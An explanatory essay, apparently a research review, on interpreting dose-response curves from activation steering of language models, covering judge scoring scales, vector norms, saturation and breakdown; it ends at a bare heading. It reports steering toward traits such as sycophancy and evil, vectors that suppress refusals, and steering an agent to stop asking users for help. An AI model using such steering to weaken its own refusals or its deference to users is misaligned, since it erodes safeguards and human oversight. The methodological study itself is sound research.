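# Interpreting dose-response curves of steering strength against judge trait scores

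## How persona steering experiments produce a dose-response curve

Persona steering changes a language model's behavior as it runs, without retraining it or adding instructions to the prompt. The model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to produce each next word. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer can make the answers more flattering, for example, or more malicious. The vector is first multiplied by a number called the steering coefficient, α, which serves as the dose. At α = 0 the model runs as usual. As α grows, the answers tend to show more of the trait, and at some point the text starts to become incoherent.

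To measure how strongly each answer shows the trait, experimenters have a second language model, the judge, score it, usually from 0 to 100. They average the scores at each steering coefficient α and plot the averages against α. The plot resembles a pharmacologist's dose-response curve for a drug. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) set out this protocol, and several groups reused it in 2026 with small changes. Many of them also compared the curves, to rank traits by how far their scores move or to pick the layer where steering works best. Whether such comparisons are valid depends on how the scores are produced.

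### From two instructions to one vector

*Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests its own trained controller, but it also includes ordinary steering as a comparison, with a protocol close to the standard one. One of the traits studied is sycophancy, which means flattering users and agreeing with them whether or not they are right.

Persona steering experiments represent a trait with pairs of opposing system prompts (text placed before the conversation to set the model's manner). Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) use five such pairs in *Steering at the Source*. In one pair, the first prompt reads "Frequently use flattery and excessive agreement to build rapport with the user", and the opposing prompt includes "respectful engagement rather than flattery". The model answers the same 20 questions under all ten prompts, which produces 100 answers under prompts that encourage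 the trait and 100 under prompts that discourage it.

For every answer the experimenters record the activations at a chosen layer and average them over the answer's tokens, the word-pieces in which the model reads and writes. If h(x) stands for the averaged activation of answer x, the steering vector is a difference of two means:

v = (mean of h(x) over answers with the trait) − (mean of h(x) over answers without it)

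Subject matter and language are much the same on both sides, so they largely cancel. The remaining difference comes from the two sets of instructions and is ideally mostly sycophancy.

Research groups build steering vectors in different ways. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built a vector for altruism from 50 moral dilemmas, with five prompts urging altruism and five urging the opposite. They kept a pair of answers only if the judge scored the altruistic answer at least 50 and the other below 50.

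### Steering and scoring

During the test the flattering instructions are gone. The model gets a plain question, and at layer 20 (counting from zero) the experimenters' code shifts the activation as the model generates its answer:

h ← h + αv

Jin and colleagues tested thirteen values of α, from 0 to 6 in steps of 0.5. At each value, they asked the model 20 held-out questions, which had not been used to build the vector, and generated ten answers per question with random sampling so that the answers would differ. One question asks whether modern architecture lacks the charm of historical styles, which gives a sycophantic model an opinion to agree with. Each point on the curve is therefore based on 200 answers, and the whole curve on 2,600. Other groups use different ranges, such as Sun and Zhang's −5 to 5, where a negative coefficient subtracts the vector and should suppress the trait.

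The coefficient has, in the words of Jin and colleagues, "no intrinsic behavioral meaning". The judge has to supply the meaning. In most of these studies the judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which receives a description of the trait, the question and the answer, and must respond with a number. The rubric that Izawa and colleagues print puts words to the two ends only: 0 is "trait not present at all" and 100 is "trait strongly present". It has no description of a 25 or a 50, and no rule for how much more sycophantic an answer must be to earn ten points more. (The recorded score is an average over the whole numbers the judge might have produced, weighted by their probabilities, so fractions occur.)

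A separate request to the judge yields a coherence score, also from 0 to 100, for how intelligible the answer is. A false or nasty answer can still score 100 for coherence if it is clear. The two scores often part ways as the dose rises. Izawa and colleagues show single answers from a persona they named "loser", a chronic defeatist, replying to someone who has missed a project deadline. Here the defeatist system prompt stayed in place, so the trait was present from the start:

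| Coefficient | Trait score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8 | 89.5 |
| 1.0 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| 2.0 | 94.9 | 52.8 |
| 2.5 | 95.8 | 37.1 |

Jin and colleagues average the trait scores within each question and then across questions. Plotting the thirteen averages against α gives the dose-response curve. Most groups then ignore the part of the curve where the text has degraded too far, but they use different cutoffs. Jin and colleagues require a mean coherence of 75. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which steers models toward eight traits associated with mental-health crises, uses a threshold of 50. Instead of a coherence threshold, *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) drops any setting that raises perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is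 under a language model, by more than half.

### Gain and slope

A curve is awkward to put in a ranking, so papers boil it down to a number. The commonest is the gain. If s(α) is the mean trait score at coefficient α, then

Δ(α) = s(α) − s(0)

that is, the score at some chosen dose minus the score without steering. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, choose α = 2.5, the top of their range, and average the gain over the layers they tested.

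The slope uses every point on the curve instead of two. It is the gradient of the straight line that comes closest to the points by least squares:

b = Σ(αᵢ − ᾱ)(sᵢ − s̄) / Σ(αᵢ − ᾱ)²

where the bars mark averages over the coefficients in the chosen range. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, named this slope "steerability", and the word has stuck. What they fitted it to was something else, however. Their models chose between two options, one of which expressed the trait, and the quantity on the vertical axis was the difference between the two options' logits. A logit is the raw score a model assigns to a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities, and it can be any number, however large or small. Fitting the same line to judge scores takes over the formula and leaves that property behind.

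*PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports mean trait scores at four steering coefficients for ten traits drawn from the Big Five, the standard five-dimensional description of human personality. Five of the ten are shown below, with gain and slope calculated using the formulas above.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | Gain at α = 2 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | 52.3 | 26.3 |
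| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | 83.8 | 30.3 |
| Solitary | 9.2 | 30.5 | 46.3 | 62.4 | 31.9 | 17.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | 13.1 | 5.3 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 | −0.8 | 7.2 |

For "outgoing", the coefficients average 0.5 and differ from that average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The squares of these differences sum to 5. Dividing the numerator of the slope formula, 131.55, by 5 gives a slope of 26.3 points per unit of α.

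The gain depends on the α at which it is measured, and the slope depends on the range of α used to fit the line. Of the first two traits, "nervous" has a much larger gain than "outgoing" at α = 2, but a smaller one at α = 1 (32.6 points against 39.6). "Dependable" has a positive slope but a slightly negative gain. Its positive slope comes entirely from negative values of α, where subtracting the vector made the model less dependable. A line fitted only from 0 to 2 would slope very slightly downward.

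### Order, distance and the ends of the scale

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that second place beat third, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences in the number also stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an interval scale, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Multiplying the numbers on an interval scale by a positive constant and adding another constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, loses no information. On an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order loses no information.

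Tan and colleagues used the difference between the logits of two options. Plotting the probability of the trait-expressing option instead would have kept the cases in the same order, because the probability rises whenever the logit difference does, but it would have changed the distances between them. With two options, logit differences of 0, 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of about 50, 88 and 98 percent, so two equal steps in logit difference become steps of 38 and 10 percentage points. They preferred the logit difference partly because they expected it to be closer to linear in the model's activations.

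For trait scores, nobody knows in advance which spacing is right. The experimenter wants to measure latent expression, the degree of the trait actually present in the answer, and the judge's score is only a reading of it. If the scores are merely ordinal, we can replace each mean in the table with its square root, because this preserves their order. The gains at α = 1 then become 2.5 for "outgoing" and 3.1 for "nervous", so "nervous" now has the larger gain instead of the smaller one.

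The trait score also has a ceiling and a floor. Once a judge has given an answer 100, it cannot score a more sycophantic answer any higher. "Dependable" starts at 93.5, and Feng and colleagues attribute its failure to rise to the ceiling. Its headroom, the distance between the unsteered score and the top of the scale, is 6.5 points, so no steering vector could have given it a gain of 10. The floor limits suppression in the same way. "Self-interested" starts at 7.7 and can fall by at most that much.

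Saturation is the flattening of a curve as the dose keeps rising, and it can happen for reasons unrelated to the bounds. The steered model may stop expressing the trait more strongly, or it may continue to do so while the judge's scale no longer registers the difference. The plotted averages look the same in both cases. The score for "outgoing" rises almost 40 points from α = 0 to α = 1 and then fewer than 13. The four numbers alone are not enough to tell which kind of flattening this is.

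### What the comparisons assume

To choose a layer for a given trait, *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* steers at each candidate layer with α = 2 and picks the one with the highest trait score among those that keep coherence at 50 or above. Finding the highest score and applying a cut-off both depend only on the order of the scores. Zeng and colleagues define the best layer by the largest increase in score, which is equivalent to the highest score because the vector does nothing at α = 0, so every layer starts from the same score apart from sampling noise. Claiming that one layer is twice as effective as another would also require the distances between scores to be meaningful.

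Ranking traits by steerability is harder because their gains start from different places on the scale. Zeng and colleagues name the "most-steerable" traits in each of two models, with hyperbole first in both. This comparison is valid only if ten points near the bottom of the scale represent as much change as ten points in the middle. Ten points must also represent the same amount of change under the rubric for hyperbole as under the rubric for, say, impoliteness, which even a perfect interval scale for each trait would not guarantee.

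Claims about the shape of a curve divide in a similar way. Hoppe and colleagues report both a "monotonic relationship" between coefficient and trait and a "predictable linearity". A monotonic relationship is about order: a higher dose gives more of the trait. Linearity means that equal doses add equal amounts of the trait, which is meaningful only if the score has equal intervals. Feng and colleagues also claim "strong linearity", for scores on an adapted personality questionnaire, because the correlations are above 0.9 for most traits. Correlations of that size are weak evidence of linearity. The "nervous" scores in the table correlate with the coefficient at 0.95, even though they rise by 6.4 points, then 32.6, then 51.2.

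Even claims about the order of points on the curve depend on the distances between scores, because each point is an average. Two answers that score 50 each have a lower mean than two that score 10 and 95, but a higher mean if the scores are first replaced by their square roots. A rise in the mean is certain to survive any rescaling that preserves the order of scores only if, at every cut-off, the stronger dose has at least as large a share of answers above it as the weaker dose.

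In one of Sun and Zhang's games, the steered model has cost another player $100 and decides how much to pay in reparation, so the judge's altruism rating can be compared with a dollar amount. When the steering coefficient β rose from 0 to 5, the rating tripled but the payment rose by only 50 percent. Saying that the rating tripled assumes that the judge's scale has a meaningful zero and equal intervals. Sun and Zhang interpret the gap as a sign that the model's rhetoric changed more than its conduct. They may be right, since the judge reads the justification along with the offer. But a judge that spreads its scores too widely over the lower part of the scale would produce the same gap even if the rhetoric did not change.

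## What one unit of the steering coefficient means

The slope for "outgoing" was 26.3 judge points per unit of α. Judge points have a fixed range, but the size of a unit of α varies because α multiplies steering vectors of different lengths.

The length of a vector, or its norm ‖v‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Adding αv to an activation moves it a distance of α‖v‖. Suppose one trait's vector has length 10, another's has length 20, and both traits gain 3 points per unit of distance. One unit of α moves the activations by 10 in the first case and 20 in the second, so the slopes are 30 and 60. The second trait looks twice as steerable, although the model responds the same way to equal displacements. Doubling the first vector and halving every coefficient would raise the first slope to 60 without changing the model's answers.

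The ceiling can again hide this difference. If both traits start at a score of 10 and rise at the same rate per unit of displacement until they reach 100, the scores at α = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 10, 40, 70 and 100 for the first trait and 10, 70, 100 and 100 for the second. The least-squares slope is 30 for both. The same range of α can cover different ranges of displacement for different traits.

### Why vectors differ in length

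When the steering vector is a difference of means, its length is the distance between the average activations of two groups of answers. It grows if the prompts push the groups further apart, and it also depends on the choice of comparison group. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use two kinds: answers that show the opposite of the trait, and text that the model generates from an empty prompt. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, start instead from the average of all the classes in their dataset. With only two classes, that average lies halfway between them, so the vector would point the same way as the ordinary difference but have half the length, and the slope per unit of α would halve too. (Xenos and colleagues discard the length before steering, so their own results do not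 depend on it.)

The same coefficient can displace activations by very different amounts. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a Qwen model that could call tools or ask the user for help. The autonomy vector had length 10.58 and the deference vector had length 28.54, so at α = 3 the first displaces an activation by about 32 and the second by about 86.

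Yap's vectors come from a regression that predicts whether a prompt calls for the trait, with the regression weights converted into a direction in the model's activations. These weights tend to be larger when the two groups of prompts have closer activations, since a smaller gap then has to produce the same change in the prediction. A long vector can therefore mean that the groups are close together, whereas a long difference-of-means vector means that they are far apart.

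Comparisons between models have the same problem. The main experiments in *Persona Non Grata* (2026) keep α at 1.0 for every model, although a separate check with other coefficients supported the main result. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) built difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as Paris in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At α = 1, the vectors displaced the activation by 12 to 27 percent of its own length, with no clear relation to model size.

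When Wu and colleagues used raw coefficients and a fixed layer, larger models seemed steadily easier to steer. When they instead expressed the dose relative to the activations and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the remaining trend was 0.31 per doubling of model size (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). Changing the outcome measure or the way of choosing layer and strength also removed the trend, so the raw unit was not its only cause. Their outcome was a difference in log-probabilities, so the problem with the dose axis arises even without a judge.

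### Distance, relative size and angle

Jin et al. and Taimeskhanov et al. multiply the raw difference vector by α, so α = 1 adds the whole average gap between the two groups of answers. A given α adds the same share of that gap for every trait, but the distance differs from trait to trait. When Jin et al. compared three ways of computing a direction, they gave all three vectors the same length within each trait. This made the doses equal in distance between methods, but not between traits.

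Dividing the vector by its length makes α itself the distance:

h ← h + αv/‖v‖

Feng and colleagues do this by default when their system combines several traits in one conversation. Without it, the longest vector would dominate the sum.

Moving an activation a given distance changes it proportionally more if it is short, and activations usually get longer as they pass through the model. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which is also where experimenters usually add the steering vector. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simple case in which the outputs all have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The length of their sum then grows with the square root of the number of outputs, so four times as many outputs give a sum twice as long.

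The norm grows much more in some models than in others. Across the layers analysed in *Intrinsic Structure* (2026), it grew by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, but only 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B. Some designs prevent this growth. Beam, for example, divides the running total by the square root of the number of outputs, which keeps its size roughly constant.

This matters because most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each layer processes it. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, the next computation then depends far more on the activation's direction than on its length. Turning the activation by the same amount therefore takes a larger update at a later layer. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes this point about the model's own layers, and it applies equally to a steering vector.

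One remedy is to set the dose as a fraction c of the activation norm:

h ← h + c‖h‖v/‖v‖

Wu and colleagues use this formula with the norm at the chosen layer, whereas Xenos and colleagues use the norm of each token they steer. The two can differ sharply at the start of a text. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B, the norm at the first token position is 11 times as large as at other positions. Including the first token in the average over a 20-token prompt would raise that average by half. Scaling each token separately avoids this, but moves the first token 11 times as far as its neighbours.

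Even the same fraction may have different effects at different layers. After the rescaling, each layer multiplies the entries by learned weights, and these weights change systematically with depth in the 16 language models that *LayerRoPE* (2026) covers.

The dose can also be an angle. Angular Steering, one of the methods that Xenos and colleagues tested, rotates activations within a fixed plane. This holds the change of direction constant and leaves the length of the activation as it was. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, gives a formula that connects the angle with ordinary additive steering. For a steering vector of length one, let g = α/‖h‖, and let c₀ be the cosine of the angle between the unsteered activation and the vector. After steering, the angle θ between them satisfies

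cos θ = (c₀ + g) / √(1 + 2c₀g + g²)

If the activation starts at right angles to the vector (c₀ = 0), a displacement as long as the activation (g = 1) turns the activation by 45 degrees. Doubling the displacement adds only another 18 degrees. At large doses, equal increases in relative distance therefore turn the activation by unequal angles.

The choice of unit can change a comparison completely. Return to the two vectors of length 10 and 20, and suppose that the first acts at a layer where activations have length 50 and the second at a layer where they have length 200. Both traits still gain 3 points per unit of distance. For small doses, with activations starting at right angles to the vectors, the slopes are:

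| Unit of dose | What it holds constant | First trait | Second trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference vector | Share of the gap between the two groups of answers | 30 | 60 |
| Unit-length vector | Distance | 3 | 3 |
| 1 percent of the activation norm | Distance relative to the activation's length | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1 degree of rotation | Change of direction | 2.6 | 10.5 |

Depending on the unit, the second trait is twice as steerable as the first, equally steerable, or four times as steerable, and each answer is correct for its unit. The argument for using relative distance or angle is that later layers respond mainly to direction. However, this argument concerns the next layer's input, and the judge scores the final text.

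A reader can convert between the first three units if a paper reports ‖v‖ and ‖h‖. Dividing a slope by ‖v‖ gives points per unit of distance, and multiplying the result by ‖h‖ gives points per full activation norm. For two traits steered at the same layer of the same model, ‖h‖ is about the same, so dividing each slope by its own ‖v‖ is enough to compare the traits at equal doses.

### A test of normalising by activation norm

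If relative distance were the right unit for comparing models, they should need roughly similar relative doses to produce similar effects. Pinto tested this with vectors that made open models refuse requests more or less often. Each answer counted as either a coherent refusal or not. Pinto fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and found its midpoint, the coefficient at which the curve is halfway between its lower and upper plateaus.

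In ordinary chat, the midpoints for the six usable cases, from five models, varied 479-fold, from 4.8 in Llama-3.1-8B to 2,320 in Gemma-3-12B. Pinto's angle formula treats the steering direction as having length one, so these coefficients are already distances. The doses were not comparable even though every vector had the same length.

Pinto then divided each midpoint by the model's activation norm in chat. The spread fell to 21.7-fold, still above the tenfold limit Pinto had set in advance for calling the doses comparable. Pinto says this removed about 96 percent of the spread, but on a logarithmic scale, which is more natural for ratios, it removed about half.

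The result depends heavily on Gemma-3-12B, which Pinto added after the other five cases. Those five have a normalised spread of 2.68, well within the limit, but their raw midpoints run from 4.8 to 33.0, a 6.8-fold spread that would have passed without normalising. The test became demanding only when Pinto added Gemma, and it then failed. Measurement error in the norm is unlikely to explain the failure, because Pinto measured the norm at the steered layer on the same 200 prompts and it varied by only about 5 percent.

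Differences also remain within a single model. Qwen2.5-7B had a midpoint of 17.0 when the vector suppressed refusals and 33.0 when it induced them. Dividing both by the same model-wide norm leaves the second almost twice the first.

### The same command in different prompts

The coefficient also sets only the size of the change at the layer where the code adds αv. Later layers may amplify or weaken that change. Pinto cites an earlier measurement that compared the same injection in chat and in agent use, where the model reasons over several turns and calls tools. At the final layer, the injection's strength in agent use was between 0.83 and 1.16 times its strength in chat.

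Pinto then measured the displacement delivered per unit of α for chat prompts of about 44 tokens and agent prompts of about 188. In Llama-3.1-8B, displacement per unit was 19.3 percent higher for the agent prompt than for the chat prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, with the vector that suppresses refusals, it was 2.5 percent lower. The measurements cover three cases in two models, at one dose each, so they show that displacement per unit can differ between prompts but give little evidence of how much it usually differs.

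Correcting for delivery widens the gap between the two settings for Llama, whose midpoint was 4.8 in chat and 5.9 as an agent. Each unit delivered more displacement in the agent prompt, so a smaller coefficient should have been enough there, yet the midpoint was higher. Measured in the displacement that a unit delivers in chat, the agent midpoint is about 7.0, which increases the gap from 1.0 to 2.1.

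Activation norms do not explain the gap either. In the five cases where Pinto compared them, the norms were 9 to 14 percent smaller in the agent prompts, so the same α was a larger dose relative to the norm. That should have lowered every agent midpoint, but Llama's rose. With the same model and vector, a displacement of the same size affected Llama's refusals less in the agent prompt than in the other prompt.

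Normalising corrects for the arbitrary length of the steering vector and, if the dose is a fraction of the activation norm, for the size of the activations. The model may still respond differently to displacements of the same size, depending on their direction and the prompt. Yap's experiments show how much direction can matter. At α = 3, the vector for eagerness to use tools produced a perturbation 12.8 times the root-mean-square size of the activations, and the model still called tools in 74 percent of the test scenarios. The deference vector produced a smaller perturbation, 10.2 times that size, but the model stopped calling tools altogether.

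## How a steered model's output changes as the coefficient rises

Dose-response curves are rarely straight, even when the dose is in a sensible unit. Part of the curvature comes from the steered model rather than the judge. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1.

The simplest account is that each unit of α adds the same amount to the log-odds of the target concept over an alternative, where something with probability p has log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives this from the assumption that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. The concept's probability then follows an S-shaped curve as α rises, because a fixed step in log-odds changes probability least near 0 and 100 percent.

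### A model simple enough to solve

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out the curve for difference-of-means vectors in a simplified model. A concept in this model is a set of tokens, and each token and each context (the text so far) belongs to exactly one concept. A token z follows contexts of its own concept with probability a_z and all other contexts with a lower probability b_z. The model gives each context a vector h and multiplies it by a matrix to get the logits, with no layers in between. They assume perfect training, so the model reproduces the probabilities in its data exactly.

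The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between contexts of the target concept and an equal number of other contexts. Because the step from h to the logits is linear, steering adds αM(z) to the logit of token z. Here M(z) is the token's average log-probability over the target contexts minus its average over the others. The steered probability is then

p_α(z) = p(z)·exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·exp(αM(z′))

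where the sum runs over all tokens.

As an invented example, take a vocabulary of three tokens and a vector for cruelty. "Vicious" and "harsh" belong to the target concept, with M = 1.8 and 0.8, and "table" does not, with M = −0.2. If the tokens start at 1, 9 and 90 percent, the formula gives these percentages:

| α | "vicious" | "harsh" | "table" | Target concept in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
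| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 90.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 20.1 | 73.9 | 26.1 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 31.5 | 42.6 | 57.4 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| 4 | 83.7 | 13.8 | 2.5 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 93.9 | 5.7 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

"Harsh" belongs to the target concept, but its probability falls after α = 2. A token's probability rises only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering moves probability toward tokens with a high M, which raises that average until it exceeds every M except the largest. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise and then fall, although the token with the largest M rises throughout and the one with the smallest falls throughout. Tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than tokens inside it, because M is positive for target tokens and zero or negative for the rest.

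The total probability of the target concept, F, behaves more simply. It changes at the rate

dF/dα = F(1 − F)·G(α)

where G is the average M inside the target concept minus the average outside it. The factor F(1 − F) makes growth slow near 0 and near 1. Solving the equation gives

F(α) = ½[1 + tanh((r + ν(α))/2)]

where r is the log-odds of the concept without steering and ν(α) is the sum of G from 0 to α. The tanh alone constrains very little, since one can write any number between 0 and 1 in this form. The substance of the result is that ν always increases for the target concept, and never faster than the difference between the largest and smallest M. In the example, the log-odds rise by 1.2 between α = 0 and 1 but by 1.9 between 4 and 5, so the curve is S-shaped without being exactly the curve that constant steps in log-odds would give.

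The rise and fall of single tokens depends on assuming the linear step and perfect training. The steady rise of the target concept also depends on the signs of M, which follow from assuming that each token has only two possible probabilities, a_z and b_z. Without that assumption, some target tokens could have a negative M, and the concept might not rise at every dose. To show that target tokens peak at a positive α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also assume that the starting context lies outside the target concept and that concepts rarely mix.

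They acknowledge that real contexts mix concepts and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of tokens. This matters especially for persona traits, because a sycophantic answer can consist entirely of ordinary words, such as "you are right".

The same model also predicts that steering raises cross-entropy, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. Near α = 0, the increase grows with the square of α, so halving a small coefficient cuts the increase to about a quarter but only roughly halves the gain in the target concept. On a million tokens of web text, the real models' cross-entropy curves were U-shaped around zero and levelled off at large coefficients.

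### What happens at very large coefficients

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that in real transformers, as α grows, the logits approach fixed values that are the same for every prompt. This result requires neither perfect training nor the two-probability assumption. The steered activation passes along the residual stream to a final normalisation, which rescales it before the model computes the logits. The layers on the way add their own outputs, but each layer normalises its input first, so these additions stay bounded however large α becomes. The term αv keeps growing until it is much larger than everything else in the activation, and in the limit only the direction of v is left after the final normalisation.

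So the curve has to level off eventually, even without a judge. The height of the plateau depends on which tokens the direction v favours at the output. In the simplified model, the logits grow without limit, so all the probability ends up on the tokens with the largest M. In a transformer, the logits stop growing, so several tokens can share the probability, and the target concept may settle well below 100 percent. The proof does not give the α at which any of this begins.

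### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered eleven models toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying, sycophancy and mathematics. The models ranged from a one-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B. The researchers first plotted the probabilities of the eight tokens that were most likely at α = 200. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. Most of the tokens were related to the concept, such as "laughter" for joy and "murderous" for evil. Selecting tokens by their probability at α = 200 leaves out any that had already become unlikely by then.

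The study measured how often whole texts expressed a concept by sampling 32 completions of each of 12 prompts at every strength, or 384 texts per point. A judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled each text 1 if it expressed the concept and 0 if not. The share of 1s mostly followed an S-shaped curve, although the appendix calls the prediction only "partially verified (more often true than false)".

The curves were more erratic when the vector was applied at an early layer, less consistent in Llama 2, and less clean for lying than for joy. In some cases the most likely token over a range of α was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated. In another exception, Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, and the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise occurred because the judge wrongly labelled texts with words like "cold" and "sad" as evil. Giving the judge a more precise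 instruction, with examples of what should not count, removed most of this rise.

These curves test the theory only indirectly. The theory concerns the next token, whereas the judge evaluated whole completions and was told to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a text that made no sense. If each token in a 100-token text independently has a 1 percent chance of being such a word, 63 percent of texts will contain at least one. At 5 percent per token, more than 99 percent will. The share of positive texts can therefore reach its maximum while the token probabilities are still early in their rise. Conversely, Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the measured curve can stay flat when concept tokens become more likely but remain too rare to appear in the samples.

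### Flattening without a ceiling

The bend remains on a plot of log-odds, so it doesn't come only from converting log-odds into probabilities. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired each question with two prewritten answers, one that expressed a concept and one that expressed its opposite. They measured the steered model's preference as the difference between the log-probabilities it assigned to the two answers. To measure whether the model was still doing the task, they computed the log-odds that it would produce either of the two answers, which they called utility.

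In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose almost linearly at small values of the steering coefficient α, then curved and levelled off. Utility was highest near α = 0 and fell in both directions before it also levelled off. Preference has no upper limit and no judge scored it, so the flattening must come from the model.

Xu and colleagues explain it by supposing that a model's activations normally stay within a limited region. Steering far enough takes them out of the region, and the later layers can no longer process them reliably. In their formula, D(α) stands for how reliably the layers still work, on a scale from 1 down to 0:

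preference = (kα + β)·D(α) + c

Here k is the initial slope, β depends on the unsteered activation and c is a constant. This curve can level off or turn back down, depending on how fast D shrinks. The formula fits the measurements closely, with R² (the share of variance it accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings. But D alone has three adjustable parameters for positive coefficients and another three for negative ones. A formula that flexible would fit many smooth curves, so the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Normalisation alone also makes preference level off as α becomes large.

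### Curves that rise and then fall

In many persona experiments the trait score peaks and then declines instead of leveling off. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors at coefficients from 1 to 20. The behaviors included personality traits, deception, and talking like a pirate or Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores typically followed an inverted U, rising at small coefficients, peaking at low to moderate ones and then falling. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and came close to zero at the largest coefficients.

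Most personas had a negative slope over this range, even though moderate steering raised their scores. A few behaviors, mainly formatting, benefited from stronger steering. It is less clear which categories respond best. Personas such as the pirate peak higher than personality traits in the description of the dose curves, but in a comparison with prompting, steering averages 90.8 for personality traits and 67.1 for personas.

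For one persona, a vegan, Bas and Novak also varied the number of examples used to build the vector. The score peaked at a low coefficient with few examples and kept rising to higher coefficients with more. They conclude that more data permits stronger steering. But the difference between the two sets of activations also shrank as they added examples. If the vector became shorter, the same coefficient would move the activations less, which alone would shift the peak to a higher coefficient.

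The rise and fall does not depend on having a judge. Yap counted the steered Qwen model's requests to the user and its other tool calls, such as web searches, in 50 scenarios. These are the results for the autonomy vector:

| α | Requests to the user per scenario | Other tool calls per scenario | Scenarios with no tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 38% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2.10 | 30% |
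| 3 | 0.02 | 1.92 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Asking the user is itself a tool call, so the last column counts scenarios in which the model neither asks the user nor calls any other tool. The number of other tool calls rises and then falls as α increases. Requests to the user fall to almost zero by α = 3 and stay there. Yap's yes-or-no measure counts a scenario as autonomous if the model never asks the user, so the model gets a perfect autonomy score at α = 5 and 10 even though it does nothing.

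Yap distinguishes three response patterns. Autonomy and deference follow a smooth inverted U. Persistence and risk calibration show only suppression, in which the model asks for help less often but does nothing else instead. Eagerness to use tools goes through what Yap calls a phase transition. The share of scenarios with no tool call rises from 38 percent to 52 and then 58 percent, then drops to 26 percent at α = 3, but the average number of other tool calls rises at every step, from 0.30 to 0.72, 1.48 and 4.00. Whether the response reverses therefore depends on which outcome is plotted, and the evidence for a transition comes from three steered doses.

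### When the text breaks down

Strong steering can lower a trait score without weakening the trait, because the model stops producing answers. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) added a vector for the role of a pacifist to Qwen 3 32B. At a coefficient of 500, the model repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over. A judge could reasonably give this text a sycophancy score near zero, since it doesn't agree with anyone, even though the model has not started to disagree more often or flatter less, as a less sycophantic model would.

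The effect on the average is simple arithmetic. If a share g of the answers is garbled,

mean score = (1 − g)·(mean of intelligible answers) + g·(mean of garbled answers)

Suppose that a larger coefficient raises the mean sycophancy score of the intelligible answers from 80 to 90, but also raises the share of garbled answers from 5 to 50 percent. If garbled answers score 5, the overall mean falls from 76 to 48, even though every intelligible answer may have become more sycophantic. Averaging only the intelligible answers would show the rise, but it could bias the result, because the answers that stay intelligible at a high coefficient may be the ones that the vector affected least.

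Garbled text can still score high on a trait. Under the permissive instruction that Taimeskhanov and colleagues first gave their judge, a meaningless string of violent words would count as evil, so the curve can stay high after the text has broken down. How the judge treats nonsense may therefore explain some of the difference between their S-shaped curves and the inverted U of Bas and Novak, though the models and traits also differ. Applying a coherence cutoff, as Jin and colleagues do, avoids this issue by discarding strong doses.

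### Telling the model's limit from the scale's

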